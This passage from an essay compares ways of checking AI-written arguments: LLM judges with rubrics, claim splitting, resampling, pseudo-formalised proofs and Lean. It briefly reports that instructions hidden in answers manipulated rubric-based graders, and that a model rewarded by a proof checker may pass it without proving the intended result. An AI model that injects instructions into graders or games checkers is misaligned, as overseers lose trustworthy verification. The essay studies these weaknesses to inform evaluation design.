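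Several of Nagl's recommendations for rubric design would change the memo's result:

- Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer, with separate labels for "not applicable" and "uncertain". A judge without the accident records could then mark the evidence as uncertain instead of giving it full marks.
- The rubric lists in advance the errors that are serious enough to fail the whole answer. If an invented central premise is on the list, clear prose can't make up for it.
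- When an answer contradicts itself, the judge must not grade whichever version would score best.
- Points go to arguments and not to bare results, so that a defensible answer the expert didn't expect can still pass.

The last of these is hard to put into practice. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who makes a good case for "no" can earn at most four points out of ten. Marking that student out of four instead would let them get a perfect score for less work. Nagl leaves the rule for such cases to the examiner and notes that nobody has tested how well automated graders handle them.

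An LLM judge can also miss errors that a good rubric covers. Nagl describes a Polish study in which language models wrote three judgments for a public-procurement exam. The official examiners failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Nobody tested whether a rule that fails any answer with a fundamental error would have changed the LLM judge's scores.

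Comparing answers in pairs can work better than a rubric when the aim is to rank them. In another study that Nagl covers, practising attorneys assessed model-written legal answers at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. But the better of two answers may still rest on an invented premise.

Rubrics also take time to write, and graders that use them can be manipulated. For one Chinese benchmark, experts spent about three hours on each task and its rubric. Rubrics written by language models tend to be worse than those written by experts. In tests of rubric-based graders, instructions hidden in the answer influenced the grade in 56.9% of attacks.

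When the judge has the correct answer, the rest of the prompt matters less. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the correct answer supplied. On average, the designs were right 96.5% of the time.

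Detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, and with the longest, about 11 and 10. The choice of model affected the type of error even more. On 124 items where nearly all the designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance and every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection.

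The 96.5% may be too high because the judges helped set the answer key. When at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label, which settled 553 of the 600 items. A mistake that almost every judge made would therefore count as correct.

### Checking one claim at a time

A task-specific rubric is based on what the answer should contain, so it can miss a false statement that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. Claim splitting can catch such a statement because it starts from what the answer actually contains. FActScore, introduced in 2023, made the approach popular.

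1. A language model splits the text into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. For each claim, the grader retrieves relevant passages from a source, originally Wikipedia.
3. The grader decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims with support.

SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and checks it with web searches. A grader like this would isolate the memo's sentence about the trial and search for evidence. A judge that reads the memo as a whole may never do that. The search could still be inconclusive, since a small town may not publish its trials online.

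Nagl reports mixed results for LeMAJ, which splits legal answers into claims and checks each against source material. Its correctness scores had a correlation of 0.70 with experts' scores on one dataset but 0.26 on another. A judge that scored whole answers on a general correctness scale had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08. Splitting answers into claims also raised the experts' agreement on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88.

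A memo can score well on the share of supported claims and still contain the error that matters most. If only the claim about the trial is false out of 32, the memo scores 97%, even though its recommendation depends on that claim. Failing every memo with an unsupported claim would fix this, but false alarms would add up over the 32 claims, as they do with long lists of rules.

The grader can miss contradictions because it never compares the claims with each other. Suppose the next town did run a trial. The memo takes the 40% figure from last year's council newsletter and the statement that no town has tried the lower limit from a regional report published before the trial. The grader finds a real document to support each sentence and passes both. A complete and current source would expose the false claim, but many document collections contain old reports.

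Splitting also removes the links between claims. If "The next town ran a trial" and "Deaths fell from five to three" are both true, the grader would pass them without checking whether such a small change supports the recommendation. A developer who splits a text into claims therefore needs a separate check of the whole text for contradictions and weak inferences.

### Comparing repeated answers

Resampling methods need no source. They assume that a model gives the same answer each time when it knows a fact, and different answers when it invents one. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, has the model answer the same prompt several times and measures how well the extra answers support each sentence of the original. Semantic entropy, introduced the same year, groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with an entailment model, and calculates how spread out they are:

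H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. The table shows four invented cases with ten answers each.

| What the model is asked about | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact, answered correctly every time | 10 | 0 |
| An obscure fact, answered correctly six times | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 |
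| An invented trial, with results that vary | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 |
| An invented trial, with a 40% fall every time | 10 | 0 |

A grader that flags any entropy above 1 catches the trial with varying results but also wrongly flags the obscure fact. It can't distinguish the trial with a constant result from the well-known fact, because both have an entropy of 0. If the model has a 95% chance of giving the 40% figure each time, all ten answers will repeat it in about 60% of cases (0.95 to the power of 10). Taking 100 answers wouldn't help, because about 95 of them would still give that figure. Errors like this can arise when the prompt contains a false claim or when a misconception was common in the training data.

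Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, combined several such signals: agreement across ten extra answers, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and its judgment of whether its answer was right. They trained a small classifier on labelled answers to weigh these signals. The combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers.

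The gains were usually small. Chauhan and colleagues measured them with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On programming problems, the combination raised AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02, to between 0.85 and 0.89. Claims in long answers were harder to judge. For GPT-4o's claims about the world's largest rivers, one of the better combinations reached 0.71, so it put nearly three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

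Combining the signals also can't expose an error the model makes consistently and confidently, because every signal comes from the same model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, note that models often hallucinate even in answers they give with high confidence.

Chauhan and colleagues labeled the short answers by having Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them with reference answers. Two people independently checked 400 of these answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. This is among the best results for any automated grader, but the grader only had to compare a short answer with a correct one. The two people didn't check the labels for long answers, which came from comparing claims with Wikipedia.

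Resampling is also awkward to use on a finished argument. The council would need access to the model and prompt that produced the memo. Even then, a new memo might recommend the lower limit for other reasons without mentioning a trial, and the grader would have to decide whether that omission counts as disagreement.

Someone who has only the finished text can instead run the judge several times. Yang and colleagues trained a judge that sees only a question and an answer. In each run, it writes its own criteria, gives each a weight and a score, and combines the scores. The system then averages the runs. When an answer placed the 1948 Winter Olympics in Norway, the judge gave factual accuracy 60% of the weight, identified Switzerland as the actual host, and scored the answer 1 out of 10. Averaging evens out random differences between runs, but it can't supply a fact the judge lacks.

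### Rewriting a proof into separate parts

Pseudo-formalisation makes explicit the links between claims that claim splitting discards. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others, and these links must not be circular. Checking then takes four steps.

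1. A model rewrites the proof. It can also compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
2. For each module, a model checks whether the reasoning establishes the conclusion, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. Another model reads all the complaints, sets aside those that are too minor for the purpose, and gives a verdict.
4. The system repeats the whole process several times and accepts the proof only if every run does.

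The method is good at catching steps that rely on a stronger result than the one proved. One solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. It later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. In the rewritten version, the earlier result appeared next to the step that misused it, and the model rejected the step.

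Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalisation with a judge that read the original proof, using the same model for both. On 200 model-written proofs at competition level, both found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The team also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors than the judge, but after eight runs both still missed roughly 40%.

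The third test used 16 proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians acting as referees had found 24 errors. It is the most informative of the three tests because a grader had to give the right reason for each error, not just its location. With one run of GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors and the judge found 54%, with almost the same precision (77% and 76%). With so few errors in the set, that gap amounts to only about three errors. Further runs raised pseudo-formalisation's recall to 71% but hardly changed the judge's.

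Rewriting seems to help even without the separate checks. On the competition proofs, a model that read the whole rewritten proof at once did better than one that read the original. Grading each original step in isolation did worse than the full method, which suggests the full method's gain doesn't come simply from reading less text at a time.

Requiring every run to accept the proof raises recall but also causes more false alarms, because each run is another chance to reject a sound proof. The rewriting can also hide an error, because the model may fill a gap and give the checker a better proof than the author wrote. The comparison with the original should catch some of these repairs, but a language model also makes that comparison and can miss others.

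Barkallah and colleagues tested only mathematics, though they expect the approach to work for other kinds of argument. The approach might help with the memo that uses "the scheme" for two different plans. One module would have to include the claim that the £50,000 covers signs, and another the claim that signs and cameras together would halve speeding. A step concluding that £50,000 would halve speeding would then fail.

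The method would help less with the two faults in the speed-limit memo. The trial would become a premise of one module, and the system would check only whether the recommendation follows from it. The claim that no town has tried the lower limit would be a premise of another module, about publicity. Each module could pass on its own, and no step compares their premises.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

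Pseudo-formalisation still relies on a language model to decide whether each step is valid. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, replaces that judgment with fixed rules. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean's central idea as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted authors. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how long it is or how persuasive it sounds. If a correctly working kernel accepts the proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal definitions and axioms.

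Translating research into Lean used to take experts months or years, and Barkallah and colleagues developed their method partly because so much mathematics was still hard to translate. Translation is quickly becoming easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 of 722 manuscripts by an internal model is a large test of what such checks cover. The manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

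Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three withdrawn ones had none, so Lean had not checked them. This fits Lean's guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, and a randomly placed error would have had about a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without code.

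Code that comes with a paper may also prove something other than the paper's main result. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't even state the main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper had passed Lean could easily assume it did.

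OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December 2026, similarly goes further than its Lean proof. The conjecture held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the checked theorem doesn't cover.

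Even when the code does state the main theorem, the statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and it calculates 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose someone uses these numbers to define the lives saved by a trial as deaths before minus deaths after. Lean will then accept a valid proof that no trial increases deaths, because the definition counts a rise from three deaths to five as zero lives saved.

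A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every town whose trial cut deaths by 40% should keep the lower limit if the definitions implied that no such town exists. A person therefore has to check that the formal statement and the definitions behind it match the claim in the paper, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes any the author added and any steps left unproved.

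The Xena post warns that AI-written Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had run them systematically. A model rewarded for passing the checker may look for ways to pass without proving the intended result. Lean's kernel can also contain bugs, and has had at least one.

Most policy arguments can't be fully formalized because their key terms have no agreed formal meaning. Someone could still translate a simplified version of the memo into Lean, with its premises entered as assumptions. Lean could then confirm that the recommendation follows from those assumptions, but it couldn't detect that the trial they cite was invented.

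In standard logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so given the memo's contradiction, Lean would accept both a proof that the council should lower the limit and a proof that it should not. A user could guard against this by first trying to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. On the memo, this would work only after a person had decided what the two conflicting sentences refer to.
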